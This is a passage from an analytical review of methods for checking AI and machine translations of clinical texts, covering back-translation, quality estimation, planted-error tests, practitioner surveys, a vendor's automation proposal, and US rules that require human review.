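Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested two aids for physicians who can't read the language they are translating into. Google Translate translated 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions into Chinese. For each one, 65 physicians who knew no Chinese first decided, without help, whether they would give it to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence. Then 35 of them saw Google's back-translation of each sentence, and the other 30 saw a label based on quality estimation.

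In quality estimation, a model scores a translation using the source text and the translation, without a reference translation. Mehandru and colleagues used a version of COMET that works this way and sorted its scores into three labels: the meaning is consistent, most of it remains, or significant parts are missing. Three bilingual physicians had already judged whether each translation was adequate and how much harm it could do.

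The researchers weighted each decision by confidence. A decision made with full confidence gained 1 point if correct and lost 1 point if wrong, while one made with the lowest confidence gained or lost 0.2 points. The quality labels raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6 on the scale the researchers report. The back-translations made no significant difference (7.9 before, 8.6 after).

The results for dangerous sentences were the other way round. Mehandru and colleagues list these six:

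| Subject of the sentence | Risk from the translation | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and medicines to resume | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
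| No alcohol or driving while on a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |

Most physicians who saw the labels made the wrong decision on four of these sentences, probably because the labels were wrong. Nine of the 28 translations carried at least a moderate risk. The estimator rated two of them as consistent and five as keeping most of the meaning. It gave only two the lowest label, including the epilepsy sentence, which most of the physicians then caught.

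The labels still scored higher overall because 15 of the 28 translations were adequate, and physicians with labels were better at accepting those. The scoring treats withholding a good sentence as equally bad as handing over a dangerous one. A hospital is unlikely to weigh these errors equally, since a withheld sentence can go to a translator but a patient may act on a wrong dose. Mehandru and colleagues call the two aids complementary, but for a check meant mainly to prevent harm, back-translation was clearly better in this experiment. Physicians nevertheless reported more confidence in the estimator (2.6 out of 5) than in back-translation (1.6).

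These results are dated because the Google Translate of the time made mistakes that were visible in the text. Its Chinese for the epilepsy sentence included a phrase meaning "seizure of seizure", and a back-translation of garbled text usually looks garbled too. Current models rarely garble text like that. Mehandru and colleagues also chose sentences that were likely to be hard to translate. An earlier study they cite had found potentially harmful errors in 8 percent of Google's Chinese sentences and 2 percent of its Spanish ones, far fewer than nine in 28.

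### Rejecting a translation and improving one

In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021), 52 participants, nearly all native English speakers, wrote their own requests for web forms, such as a special request to a hotel, and a machine translated them into Czech or Estonian. They could reword the English as often as they liked before submitting it. Depending on the trial, they saw a back-translation, highlights on words the machine had probably mistranslated, suggested paraphrases, some combination of these, or nothing. Native speakers later rated the submitted translations.

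With back-translation alone, participants' confidence averaged 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.59 across all trials. The quality of their translations averaged 4.24, against 4.19 overall, so the aid raised confidence without noticeably improving the text. With highlights alone, confidence was much lower (2.84) and quality slightly lower (4.13). The translation system affected quality more than any of the aids did, with averages ranging from 4.10 for the weakest of three Czech systems to 4.33 for the strongest.

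The difference in tasks probably explains why back-translation helped Mehandru's physicians with dangerous sentences but didn't help these writers. A physician who sees something odd in the back-translation can withhold the sentence. A writer has to work out which English words caused the problem and find others the machine translates better, with little guidance from the back-translation. Most of the translations were also good to begin with, which left little room for improvement.

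Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, went back to accepting or rejecting a finished text. They asked English speakers with little or no Spanish whether 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 information were safe to share with a neighbor. Ten were, according to bilingual annotators, and ten needed a bilingual review first. The researchers had taken their examples from a set of human translations with errors planted by a program, including altered and missing details. Each of the 72 participants in the analysis judged every translation twice, first alone and then with one of four kinds of feedback:

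| Feedback | Correct before | Correct after | Good translations accepted | Faulty translations held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 59% | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| Short explanation by a language model | 63% | 69% | 71% | 68% |
| Back-translation | 60% | 72% | 81% | 62% |
| Table of questions and answers | 66% | 77% | 85% | 69% |

Back-translation produced the largest improvement, about 11 percentage points. The group with the question table finished with the highest accuracy, but it had also started higher, and its final accuracy was not significantly different from the back-translation group's. Ki and colleagues consider the table the most effective feedback overall, but Ki had led the development of the method behind it, so an independent test would be useful.

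The last column matters most for safety, and its results are disappointing. Guessing would hold back half of the faulty translations. Participants with back-translations held back 62 percent, and even those with the question table held back only slightly more than two thirds. The model's explanations helped participants catch about as many faulty translations as the question table did, but also led them to reject more of the good ones. Participants changed a correct decision to a wrong one in 13 percent of cases with explanations and 7 percent with back-translations.

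A project manager reviewing a questionnaire is in much the same position as the participants in the last experiment. The manager only decides whether to question an item, and the in-country consultant does any rewriting. So the finding that back-translation didn't improve quality is weaker evidence against the ten-step procedure than it first seems. The higher confidence could still do harm, because a manager who feels sure of a translation will ask the consultant fewer questions.

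### Checking a translation with questions

The question table came from *AskQE* (Ki and colleagues, 2025), a method that replaces one comparison of two long sentences with several smaller comparisons. A language model writes questions about the English source, then answers each one twice, once from the source and once from a back-translation. The method compares the two answers. The test sentences were short and had an average of 2.65 questions each.

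Suppose that "Take 2 tablets every morning with water" came back as "Take 3 tablets every morning with water". The table might look like this:

| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the back-translation | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should you take? | Tablets | Tablets | 1 |
| How many? | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| When? | Every morning | Every morning | 1 |
| With what? | Water | Water | 1 |

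*AskQE* can also turn these matches into a score. If *D* is the similarity between the two answers to a question, the score for *N* questions is the average:

score = (*D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ₙ) / *N*

The score here is 3/4, or 0.75. In a leaflet with 100 questions, the same wrong dose would lower the score to only 0.99. As in the leaflet tests, the individual answers matter more than the average.

The measure of similarity matters too. The developers tried exact matching, overlap of words and letters, and a comparison of meanings by a language network. For the pain question from earlier, the two answers might be "your worst pain" and "your pain". An exact match gives 0, which exposes the missing word. The usual word-overlap measure, called F1, gives

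F1 = 2 × (1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8,

because every word of the shorter answer appears in the longer one, and two thirds of the longer answer appears in the shorter. A reviewer who looks only at low scores might not bother with 0.8.

The second set of answers comes from a back-translation, so the questions can't reveal an error that the back-translator has removed. If *depressiv* comes back as "depressed", both answers will be the same. The model may also not generate a question about the detail that changed. For a questionnaire, people who know what each item measures could write the questions once and use them for every language.

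### Planted errors in machinery manuals

Nobody knows how many errors an ordinary translation contains, so nobody can calculate what share of them a check has missed. One way to test a check is to plant known errors in a translation and see whether the check finds them. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) did this in October 2026 with 5,332 errors in translations of operator manuals for rakes and seed drills, across 24 languages. The manuals aren't medical, but a wrong number or a missing "not" in them can also lead to injury.

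Each test sentence contained exactly one error. Oksanen used simple rules to change the numbers and units and a language model to change the words, then used other software to reject changes that hadn't produced the intended error. Another model later checked 192 wording changes and found 7 (3.6 percent) invalid.

Oksanen tested two ways for someone who reads only English to check the manuals. In the first, a model translated each sentence back into English. In the second, the model read the English and the translation together and either answered that the meaning was the same or described a difference. Both used EuroLLM-1.7B-Instruct, a small model for European languages. Oksanen tested it in each role before and after fine-tuning (further training) on material from ten other manuals by the same manufacturer.

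Most of the back-translations had no human reviewer. Instead, a program counted an error as detected if the wrong value appeared in the English, such as "300" instead of "30". The back-translation figures therefore give the share of errors a careful reader could have seen, though a tired reader would miss some of them.

| Planted error | Example | Back-translation, before tuning | Back-translation, after | Direct checker, before tuning | Direct checker, after |
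|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 30 hours becomes 300 | 97% | 93% | 26% | 85% |
| Wrong unit | 85 Nm becomes 85 N | 100% | 88% | 15% | 62% |
| Opposite word | "Switch off" becomes "switch on" | 70% | 60% | 17% | 93% |
| Weakened obligation | "Must" becomes "should" | 94% | 30% | 20% | 96% |
| Removed negation | "Must not" becomes "may" | 85% | 66% | 28% | 98% |
| Removed condition | "After cleaning" disappears | 54% | 56% | 3% | 97% |
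| All errors | | 81% | 65% | 19% | 91% |

Tuning raised the back-translator's scores on the usual measures but made it reveal fewer errors. Its COMET score rose from 80.0 to 84.9, and a score for overlap in sequences of letters rose from 50.9 to 70.7. The share of errors it made visible fell from 81 to 65 percent, and the share of weakened obligations it made visible fell from 94 to 30 percent. A company that compared only the two scores would choose the tuned version.

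One English instruction was that used oil "must be collected". For the test, Oksanen changed "must" to "should" in the Estonian translation. The tuned back-translator still produced "must", so a reviewer comparing the two English texts would have missed the change.

The model had learned what these manuals normally contain. In 40 percent of the training pairs where the English had an obligation such as "must", a faithful back-translation would not have included it. Often the difference was only stylistic, because many languages write "check the bolts" where the English has "the bolts must be checked". The model learned to add "must" anyway. It also memorized sentences. After tuning, 21 percent of its back-translations of the unaltered manuals matched the English original exactly, up from 1 percent before.

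Two further results support this explanation. The tuned models hid 71 to 73 percent of weakened obligations in sentences that resembled the training text, but only 37 to 49 percent in new ones. More training made the problem worse, and overtrained models showed just 17 percent of the weakened obligations. Oksanen had kept the version of each back-translator whose output best matched the English, which is the normal way to choose a translation system. It is a poor way to choose a back-translator, because a model that corrects every error produces the closest match to the original.

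The row for removed conditions is unreliable. Oksanen read 19 of those back-translations and saw the removal in every one, but the program detected it in only 42 percent. Detection still fell from 87 to 67 percent when that row was excluded, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. For weakened obligations, Oksanen saw the error in 9 of 9 back-translations from the untuned model and 0 of 9 from the tuned one.

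Questionnaires are at least as repetitive as manuals. EORTC deliberately reuses the same instructions, time frames and answer options. A translation company with a large archive could easily decide to train a back-translator on that archive. Such a model might turn any Spanish question about pain intensity back into "How bad was your worst pain in the past 24 hours?" because it had seen that sentence so often. Nobody has shown that this happens with questionnaires, but Oksanen's result is a good reason to test for it before using a specially trained back-translator.

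### A checker that reads both texts

Before training, the direct checker flagged 19 percent of the errors Oksanen had planted and 19 percent of the unaltered sentences, which is no better than chance. When given three worked examples, it flagged nearly everything. After training on 17,295 examples, about half of them with a planted error, it caught 91 percent of the errors and flagged 3 percent of the unaltered sentences.

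Part of the explanation is that training rewarded the checker for reporting a difference and the back-translator for restoring the expected English. Oksanen points out that the training data differed in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

The checker caught 86 to 95 percent of numbers that had become ten times larger, but only 4 to 55 percent of those that had become ten times smaller. It never caught a change from "Nm" to "N". Its training examples had included numbers doubled, halved or multiplied by 1.5, and swaps between other pairs of units. It seems to have learned those kinds of errors better than the general rule that numbers and units should match. On a medicine label, a checker with the same weakness could miss a dose that was ten times too small.

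A simple program filled these gaps by extracting the numbers and units from both texts and flagging any difference. It caught every planted number and unit error. It flagged only 0.8 percent of the unaltered sentences, but also 38 percent of a set of harmless edits, such as a changed thousands separator or "N·m" for "Nm". Together, the program and the checker caught 97 percent of the errors other than removed conditions, and flagged 4 percent of the unaltered sentences and 39 percent of the harmless edits. More careful rules for number formats in each language could probably remove many of these false alarms. The same kind of program could check that a questionnaire still has "24 hours" and a scale from 0 to 10, but it would not detect a missing "worst".

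The checker did much worse on differences that real translators had introduced. It flagged 20 of 500 unaltered Finnish sentences, but Oksanen, who reads Finnish, found a real difference in only one of the 20, a missing "whenever possible". Ten of the false alarms occurred because the checker treated *tulee*, a normal Finnish way to express an obligation, as "should". In the other nine, it reported a missing "not" where the Finnish made the same point without one.

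Oksanen also read 20 sentences that the checker had passed. Here too, one translation really differed from the English, because it had an added word. (A second mismatch came from the way Oksanen had paired the texts.) So in this sample, a flagged sentence was no more likely to contain a real difference than an unflagged one. Twenty sentences of each kind are far too few for a firm estimate. But the contrast with 91 percent on planted errors is large, so a check that does well on planted errors also needs a test on ordinary translations.

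The checker had been trained on sentences in which the planted error was the only change. Good human translators often restructure sentences, and the checker flagged some of those changes as errors. Machine translations may follow the English more closely and cause fewer false alarms, as Oksanen suggests, but they may also contain other kinds of errors, such as invented details.

General quality estimators have also had trouble with such errors. Oksanen cites a 2021 competition to detect critical errors, in which the best system for English to German reached a Matthews correlation of 0.55, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In another test from that year, even a strong estimator missed negations that had been removed and words that had been replaced with their opposites. Oksanen didn't run an estimator on the machinery manuals, so the study doesn't show whether training a special checker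 was worth the effort.

All the manuals came from one manufacturer, and 69 and 42 percent of the text in the two test manuals also appeared word for word in the training manuals. The model had 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. A large model may need no special training to compare two texts, and its back-translations may hide different errors. The study's percentages therefore don't carry over to a frontier model checking a cancer questionnaire. The study is most useful as a warning about how training can spoil a back-translator, and as a method others can copy.

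### Choosing what to review first

A bilingual reviewer can read all 30 items of a questionnaire, but not every page in a large archive. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) tested ways to find the translations most likely to be wrong. The texts were in Pali, a language of Buddhist scripture that few people can translate. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and Grok 4.3 each translated 15,493 passages into English.

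Metzger then compared several warning signs. One was rare wording in the original, which gives some indication of a passage's difficulty before anyone translates it. Another was disagreement among the three translations. For back-translation, GPT-5.5 translated the English back into Pali, and a program measured how many letter sequences matched the original. Finally, panels of language models read the Pali and the English and scored each translation from 0 to 100.

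The main test used 3,000 translations, with risky ones deliberately overrepresented. Three models with access to a published English translation decided which ones were wrong, and found major errors in 207. The table gives the share of these errors that a reviewer would have seen by reading the 10 or 20 percent of translations ranked as riskiest:

| Warning sign | Top 10% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|
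| Back-translation | 46% | 67% |
| Rare wording combined with disagreement | 47% | 71% |
| Scores from models similar to the translators | 61% | 79% |
| Scores from stronger models | 82% | 95% |

Adding back-translation to the checks for rare wording and disagreement raised the figure only from 71 to 72.5 percent, a small gain for the extra work. This result may slightly understate the value of back-translation, because comparing texts by counting matching letter sequences penalizes good paraphrases. A person comparing the meanings might have found back-translation more useful.

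The three stronger models that produced the impressive-looking scores (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) also produced the verdicts, so an error might never have been counted if all three misunderstood a Pali phrase. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, therefore judged 500 of the translations personally. By Metzger's judgments, the riskiest 10 percent contained only 47 percent of the major errors.

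Most of that drop occurred because there were more major errors than the top 10 percent of the ranking could hold. Metzger chose the 500 translations to include many difficult cases, and 91 of them had major errors. A perfect ranking would have put only 50 of those 91, or 55 percent, in the top 10 percent. The models' ranking caught 43. A fairer comparison is the chance that a randomly chosen translation with a major error ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen one without. This was 97 percent by the models' verdicts and 92 percent by Metzger's. For the panel of models similar to the translators, it fell from 89 to 79 percent.

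The scores give information about errors if the judge is stronger than the translator. A team that already translates with the best model it can get has no stronger model to use as the judge, and can expect results closer to the weaker panel's. Standard quality estimation may not be a good substitute in languages with little training data. In a small trial on the Pali translations, a public estimator from the COMET family ranked errors almost at random.

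Ranking also only sets the order of review. A reviewer who stops after the riskiest 10 percent leaves about a fifth of the major errors in place, even by the most favorable figure. That may be acceptable for an archive that would otherwise get no review, but it would be a poor way to check dose instructions.

### How much do editors catch?

Some projects have a bilingual professional review the machine's draft. In the study by Brewster and colleagues, linguists corrected discharge instructions that GPT-4o had translated in 2024. Blinded evaluators preferred the corrected version 46.5 percent of the time and the fully professional translation 28.4 percent.

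The editing times suggest that the linguists edited less thoroughly in some languages than in others. Armenian and Somali had the weakest drafts, but the linguists spent 11.2 minutes editing each Armenian text and only 3.9 minutes editing each Somali one. Yet translating the same texts from scratch took longer in Somali than in any other language, at 21.0 minutes per text.

The quick editing may have left too many of GPT-4o's errors in the Somali translation, which would explain why the corrected version still rated below the professional one. But different linguists did the translating and the editing, so the times may partly reflect how fast particular people work. The ratings measure the quality of the finished text, so they can't show how many errors the editors found. Planting a few errors in the drafts before editing would allow a direct count of how many the editors missed.

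## Surveys of practitioners and the rules they work under

The most detailed advice on using AI in linguistic validation comes from a working group of the International Society for Quality of Life Research (ISOQOL). Before writing it, McKown and colleagues searched for studies that had used AI to translate clinical outcome assessments. They screened 553 abstracts and found none that met their criteria, so they turned to six papers and presentations that group members suggested. They did not test any AI. Their recommendations, published in February 2026, therefore rest largely on a survey, interviews with five AI specialists and the group's own discussions.

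The group sent its survey to 100 people in October and November 2024, and 50 answered. Fifteen represented copyright holders, five worked for drug companies and two had helped write the 2005 ISPOR steps. The other 28 worked in translation, electronic questionnaires or AI. The group also invited two regulators, but neither replied.

### Which steps the ISOQOL group would give to AI

The table shows the recommendations next to the share of respondents who expected AI to improve or harm each step. The group wants people to oversee every use of AI.

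| Step | Recommended use of AI | Expected improvement | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept definitions | Highly recommended, for drafts | 68% | 22% |
| Forward translation | One translation by AI, one by a person | 62% | 33.5% |
| Reconciliation | Not recommended | 45.5% | 34% |
| Back-translation | One by AI, one by a person | 63% | 28% |
| Back-translation review | Limited use | 34% | 43% |
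| Review by a clinician | Not recommended | Not asked | Not asked |
| Debriefing interviews | Not recommended | 22% | 63% |
| Analysis of the interviews | Highly recommended | 60% | 23% |
| Copying the text into trial software | Highly recommended | 83% | 4% |
| Proofreading the screens | Highly recommended | 71% | 18% |
| Translation certificate | Highly recommended | 78% | 4% |

The group also highly recommends AI for recruiting patients and scheduling their interviews. The certificate, which lists the steps a project followed, should say where AI was involved.

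These recommendations don't always follow the survey responses. More respondents expected AI to improve reconciliation than to harm it, but the group thought people probably had to do this step to meet the goals of the current guidelines. More respondents expected AI to harm the back-translation review than to improve it, but the group allowed limited use because of a small test by Casale, Johnson and Nolte. In the test, GPT-4o compared back-translations with the source and labeled each item as identical, equivalent or in need of review. On about 1,000 words, it outperformed translators with more than five years of experience. The result is encouraging, but the test covered very little text, and comparing two English texts can't reveal an error that doesn't show up in the back-translation.

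The advice on forward translation fits the theory better. A person and a model probably share fewer mistakes than two sessions of the same model do, as long as the person doesn't start from the AI's draft.

Many of the authors work for organizations with a stake in the process, including IQVIA, RWS and TransPerfect, which sell linguistic validation, and the drug company Eli Lilly. Four of the five AI specialists also came from companies that sell it. The bias could be for or against AI, because these companies gain if AI lowers their costs but also if customers keep paying for a procedure with many steps. The recommendations don't bind the authors' employers. RWS's *AI-Driven Transformation of Linguistic Validation* advertises "AI-assisted reconciliation", although the group advised against using AI for that step. Lionbridge, a competitor, has tried a more limited use of AI. In *The Future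 of Linguistic Validation is Now*, Sas Olesa, Elizondo and colleagues examined whether AI could find violations of the rules in reconciliations that people had already done.

### What practitioners expect

Among the ISOQOL respondents, 73 percent called the introduction of AI a positive development, but respondents were much less keen on letting it interview patients. The AI specialists thought a model could already conduct an interview and might eventually do it as well as a trained person, but they agreed that empathy and the relationship with the patient matter.

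Some of the answers are hard to use. When asked how accurately AI could translate questionnaires into common languages, 82 percent of respondents chose "partially capable", which could describe a model that mistranslates one item in fifty or one that mistranslates half of them. A few debriefing interviews might have revealed this ambiguity.

The survey is more informative about what people would accept. Only 51 percent of respondents outside the drug companies thought that sponsors would accept AI in forward translation, but four of the five drug company representatives said it was acceptable. With only five representatives, the true share could be anywhere from 28 to 99 percent, even if the group had picked them at random. Still, the gap suggests that some translation companies may be holding back because of objections their customers don't have. The same representatives had "serious concerns"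 about giving AI all or even large parts of the process without human oversight.

*Perceptions of the Feasibility of AI-Based Machine Translation for Linguistic Validation* (Poepsel, Israel and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey of 198 linguists and linguistic validation professionals. They rated machine translation on a scale from 0 (very favorable) to 100 (very unfavorable). It scored 40.6 in general and 55.3 for linguistic validation, a significant difference. Forty-three percent wanted to see it used for linguistic validation, 38 percent were unsure and 19 percent were opposed. In their comments, 70 percent mentioned saving time and money, 45 percent mentioned lost nuance, and 58 percent considered human oversight necessary.

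Everyone who wrote that survey worked for RWS. Two of them, Poepsel and McKown, also helped write the ISOQOL recommendations, so the two surveys are not independent.

### Opinions about machine translation and the ability to recognize it

After its survey, the RWS team ran an experiment, reported in *Linguists’ Perceptions of Human- and Machine-Translated Clinical Outcome Assessment (COA) Wording* (Delgaram-Nejad, Poepsel and colleagues, 2024). The team showed 401 linguists short phrases in ten languages and asked which ones a machine had translated. The linguists expected machine translations to be too literal and to contain grammatical errors, and human translations to sound natural.

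Average accuracy ranged from 42 percent in Spanish to 58 percent in Russian. Weighted by the number of linguists in each language, it was 48 percent, about the same as guessing. But only 4 percent of the 98 Spanish linguists were right about one phrase, far fewer than if they had been guessing at random. Some human translations were very literal, which Delgaram-Nejad and colleagues think may have led linguists to mistake them for machine output.

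The result is a reason to distrust confident statements about how machine translation reads. The linguists were judging whether a human or a machine wrote each phrase, not whether it was correct, so the result doesn't show that the machine translations were as good as the human ones. One of the Chinese examples mistranslates "food aspiration", which here means food getting into the airway, as *kěwàng*, a word for longing. The researchers had also chosen simple, culturally neutral phrases and shown them out of context, and the linguists were more accurate on longer phrases.

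Surveys like these can show what holds adoption back, what evidence sponsors and copyright holders want, and which steps experts consider risky enough to test first, but not how often a model mistranslates an item or how many errors a reviewer catches. If 63 percent of respondents expect AI to harm interviews, that is a good reason to test it in a trial, but it can't predict the result. The answers also date from 2024, so they reflect experience with that year's models.

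### A vendor's proposal to automate most steps

In Cognizant's *The case for AI-forward eCOA localization* (2026), the technology company, which builds AI systems for its clients, goes much further than the ISOQOL group. It would keep the sequence of the 2005 steps but have AI do most of the work:

1. Two AI agents translate the questionnaire in separate sessions, with different settings for randomness.
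2. Another agent merges the two translations and records its reasons.
3. An agent that can't see the source translates the text back, and another looks for changes in meaning.
4. AI sorts the items and proposes corrections, which a person approves or overrides.
5. People interview the patients. AI writes the interview guide, transcribes the answers and drafts the report, which a human expert signs off.
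6. AI prepares the certificate, and a qualified person reviews and signs it.

Cognizant says that people are still involved at two points, the interviews and the certificate, but its table adds a third, the approval of the back-translation review. The person who approves it spends time in proportion to the number of items the AI flags. If the AI flags nothing, the interviewer and the patients may be the first people to read the translation. A handful of interviews could easily miss an error such as the omission of "worst" from the pain item.

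The two forward translations may also share many errors, since Cognizant doesn't require them to come from different models.

Cognizant writes that language models "equal or surpass human performance" in translating clinical questionnaires. Its own comparison table is more cautious, describing their accuracy in common languages as "approaching human benchmark". It reports no test of its proposed process and relies on studies that support much less:

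- Lu and colleagues, whose models dated from 2023, thought AI could support human translators but advised against replacing them entirely.
- Kunst and Bierwiaczonek (2023) proposed four levels of AI use, depending on the type of language. As McKown and colleagues summarize it, even the highest level has a person review the AI's translation.
- The small test by Casale, Johnson and Nolte covered only the back-translation review.

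Cognizant also cites McKown and colleagues for the claim that drug companies consider the risk of a regulator rejecting their data manageable. But the company representatives said they would want to make sure this didn't happen.

Some of Cognizant's other arguments are stronger. A model doesn't get tired by item 47 of a 60-item questionnaire, and qualified medical translators are scarce in languages such as Zulu and Malayalam. But this scarcity also means few people can check the machine's text, and the largest gaps between machine and professional translation have been in less common languages, such as Somali and Haitian Creole. A log of every prompt and output would make errors easier to trace, though the model's logged explanations are less reliable evidence.

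Cognizant expects its process to cut the time per language from 6–12 weeks to under two days. That is hardly enough time to find patients, interview them and test any changes on new readers.

The rollout plan is more careful than the rest of the proposal. For the first three months, companies would run the AI process alongside the existing one, without using the AI translations as their main product. In months four to six, AI would produce translations for internal or observational studies, and people would review all of them. AI would become the main method from the seventh month on, but only after "successful validation". Cognizant doesn't say what result would count as success. A company that follows this plan should define success before it sees the data, for example by setting the largest acceptable number of serious errors per hundred items.

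### A position in between

Williams (2024) had suggested a compromise two years earlier in *Harmonising linguistic validation with AI*. People could correct a machine's draft, or a person and a machine could each write a translation for comparison, as the ISOQOL group later recommended. Williams, who runs a linguistic validation agency, considers it inadvisable to replace the experts with technology "no matter how advanced". Read literally, that conclusion is as hard to argue with as Cognizant's enthusiasm, because no test result could change it.

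A current language model can translate a questionnaire without special training, so one of Williams's technical objections now applies mainly to companies that want to train their own systems on questionnaires. Williams wrote that AI needs huge amounts of text to learn from, while questionnaires can be as short as 50 words.

A more lasting suggestion is to extend the early translatability check of a new questionnaire to wording that is hard for AI to translate. If several models' translations of "are you able to bend?" refer to different parts of the body, the questionnaire's developers could add "your knees" to the English before anyone translates it for a trial.

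### Copyright and confidentiality

Many questionnaires are under copyright, so translating them requires the owner's permission. A translator who pastes one into a public chatbot also sends its text to the chatbot's operator, which may store it or train later models on it. The European Medicines Agency warned in its 2024 principles on language models, which McKown and colleagues quote, that a model's output could reveal sensitive information from its training data and infringe copyright.

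In the ISOQOL survey, 62 percent of respondents were concerned or extremely concerned that AI translation could contribute to illegal or inappropriate use of questionnaires. Among copyright holders, 7 of 13 were extremely concerned. On the advice of the AI specialists, the group recommends three precautions:

- Run the AI on a dedicated system, either on the company's own computers or in a closed cloud environment. A commercial model is acceptable if a copy of it runs there.
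- Encrypt any stored text, or delete it when the session ends.
- Share nothing with third parties.

The specialists considered the risk low under these conditions. Several pointed out that the ordinary process may be riskier because more than ten people handle the text in each language. The paper only reported what the five specialists said, and all five worked for companies that sell translation or AI services. Cognizant nevertheless claims that McKown and colleagues "confirmed" that a closed system is no riskier than current practice.

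Even with a secure system, a project team also needs the copyright holder's permission. Only 31 percent of the copyright holders found AI acceptable for forward translation, while 23 percent found it unacceptable and 46 percent weren't sure. A team that already has permission to translate should therefore still ask the copyright holder specifically about AI.

Williams considers building memory banks from past questionnaires to improve machine translation, but expects that ownership would be complicated and approval might take a long time. Williams also wants translators to switch off the public term banks in their software, because the origin of those translations may be unknown.

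The interviews also need protection because patients talk about their health in them. The ISOQOL group highly recommends AI for analyzing interviews but tells projects to consider patient privacy carefully. A hospital should be as cautious about pasting a transcript into an outside company's chatbot as it is about emailing the transcript to that company.

### What FDA and EMA have said about AI translations

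Neither agency appears to have told sponsors whether they may use AI to translate a trial questionnaire. In its 2025 guidance, FDA refers sponsors to best practices written with human translators in mind. McKown and colleagues note that the most widely used translation guidelines don't cover AI. In their survey, 25 percent of respondents thought regulators would accept AI in forward translation, 30 percent thought they wouldn't and 45 percent weren't sure. Fifty-seven percent expected regulators to object to AI interviews.

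Cognizant argues that FDA has not prohibited AI translation and that FDA's guidance is about rigorous methods, not who does the work. The first point may be true, but the lack of a ban doesn't mean FDA will accept the data. Cognizant also cites 2023 guidance from FDA and the Canadian and British regulators, but this appears to be a set of principles for updating medical devices that use machine learning, which has little to do with translation. EMA's principles on language models cover the use of those models in regulatory science and medicines regulation, so they don't settle whether sponsors can use AI translation either.

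For now, a sponsor can look at what the agencies have asked for in the past. According to Williams, EMA in 2005 and FDA in 2009 wanted to see:

- a description of the translation process and the patient testing
- any concerns about a particular language or culture
- the reasons for decisions
- copies of the translations
- evidence that the versions measure comparably

A project that used AI could supply all of this, and a full log would help with the first item. The reasons for decisions would be harder to supply if nobody who knows the language had made the decisions. Cognizant sensibly advises sponsors to disclose every use of AI and discuss it with the agencies before submitting anything.

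### The US rule on machine translation in health care

One binding US rule does cover machine translation. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The regulation, which appears online in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if any of these conditions applies:

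- The text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to the program.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Discharge instructions clearly meet at least one condition. A trial questionnaire probably does too, since its accuracy matters and it may contain phrases such as "downhearted and blue". eCFR's *Definitions* includes clinical research among the health programs the rule covers. A university hospital that runs a trial and receives federal health grants would therefore normally have to follow the rule, but a drug company that receives no federal assistance might not. The rule also protects people with limited English who use these programs, so it was probably not written for questionnaires given to patients in Poland.

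The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explained the requirement in a nonbinding letter, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024). In an emergency, an ambulance crew may use machine translation while someone finds an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check it as soon as practicable. If a text doesn't need human review, HHS says patients should get a warning that it may contain errors.

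Under the rule, a qualified translator must have demonstrated proficiency in both languages and be able to translate accurately and impartially, but there is no standard for the review itself. The rule doesn't specify how long a review should take or how many errors it may miss, and it doesn't require testing the text on patients. Corrections as quick as those to the Somali texts in the study by Brewster and colleagues could satisfy the rule.

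The definition of a qualified translator also fits questionnaire work awkwardly. It requires translating "without changes, omissions, or additions" while preserving the tone. Replacing the fork in the question about eating would count as a change, even though it improves the question. A reviewer who took the definition literally might undo such adaptations, so a project should give its reviewer the concept definitions.

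The review requirement remained in place after a federal court in Mississippi struck down other parts of the regulation on October 22, 2025. Those parts had extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include the section on machine translation, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against discrimination based on national origin, and the review requirement was still in the online regulations on July 20.

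On July 23, HHS (2026) announced that its regulations under a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, no longer prohibit practices merely because they have a discriminatory effect. As LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) explains, the change applies only to Title VI, so it doesn't remove the requirement for human review. It may still make HHS less inclined to pursue complaints about unintentional language barriers.

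## A checking procedure for AI-generated text

The US rule requires a qualified person to review many machine translations but doesn't specify how. Most of the ten steps for questionnaires could go into such a review, with some changes for the mistakes machines make and for texts that change every day. Nobody has tested the resulting procedure as a whole, and the evidence for its steps varies, so each step has one of these labels:

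- Tested: someone has measured this kind of check, though perhaps on another kind of text.
- Inferred: the step follows from related results or from what the checker can see.
- Untested: the step seems sensible, but nobody has measured what it adds.

### Three kinds of text

A questionnaire, a leaflet or a standard pharmacy direction is a fixed text. Someone translates it once and thousands of people read it, which can justify weeks of checking. Each patient needs a new discharge note, often shortly before leaving, so nobody can interview eight readers about each one. Some text has no source to compare it with. If a patient asks a hospital's chatbot in Spanish how to take her tablets, the model writes its answer directly in Spanish.

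| Step | Fixed text | Stream of texts | Text without a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept definition | For each item or instruction | For each type of note | Replaces the source |
| Two drafts | Compare every sentence | Software compares them and sends large differences to a person | Little use, since two good answers can differ completely |
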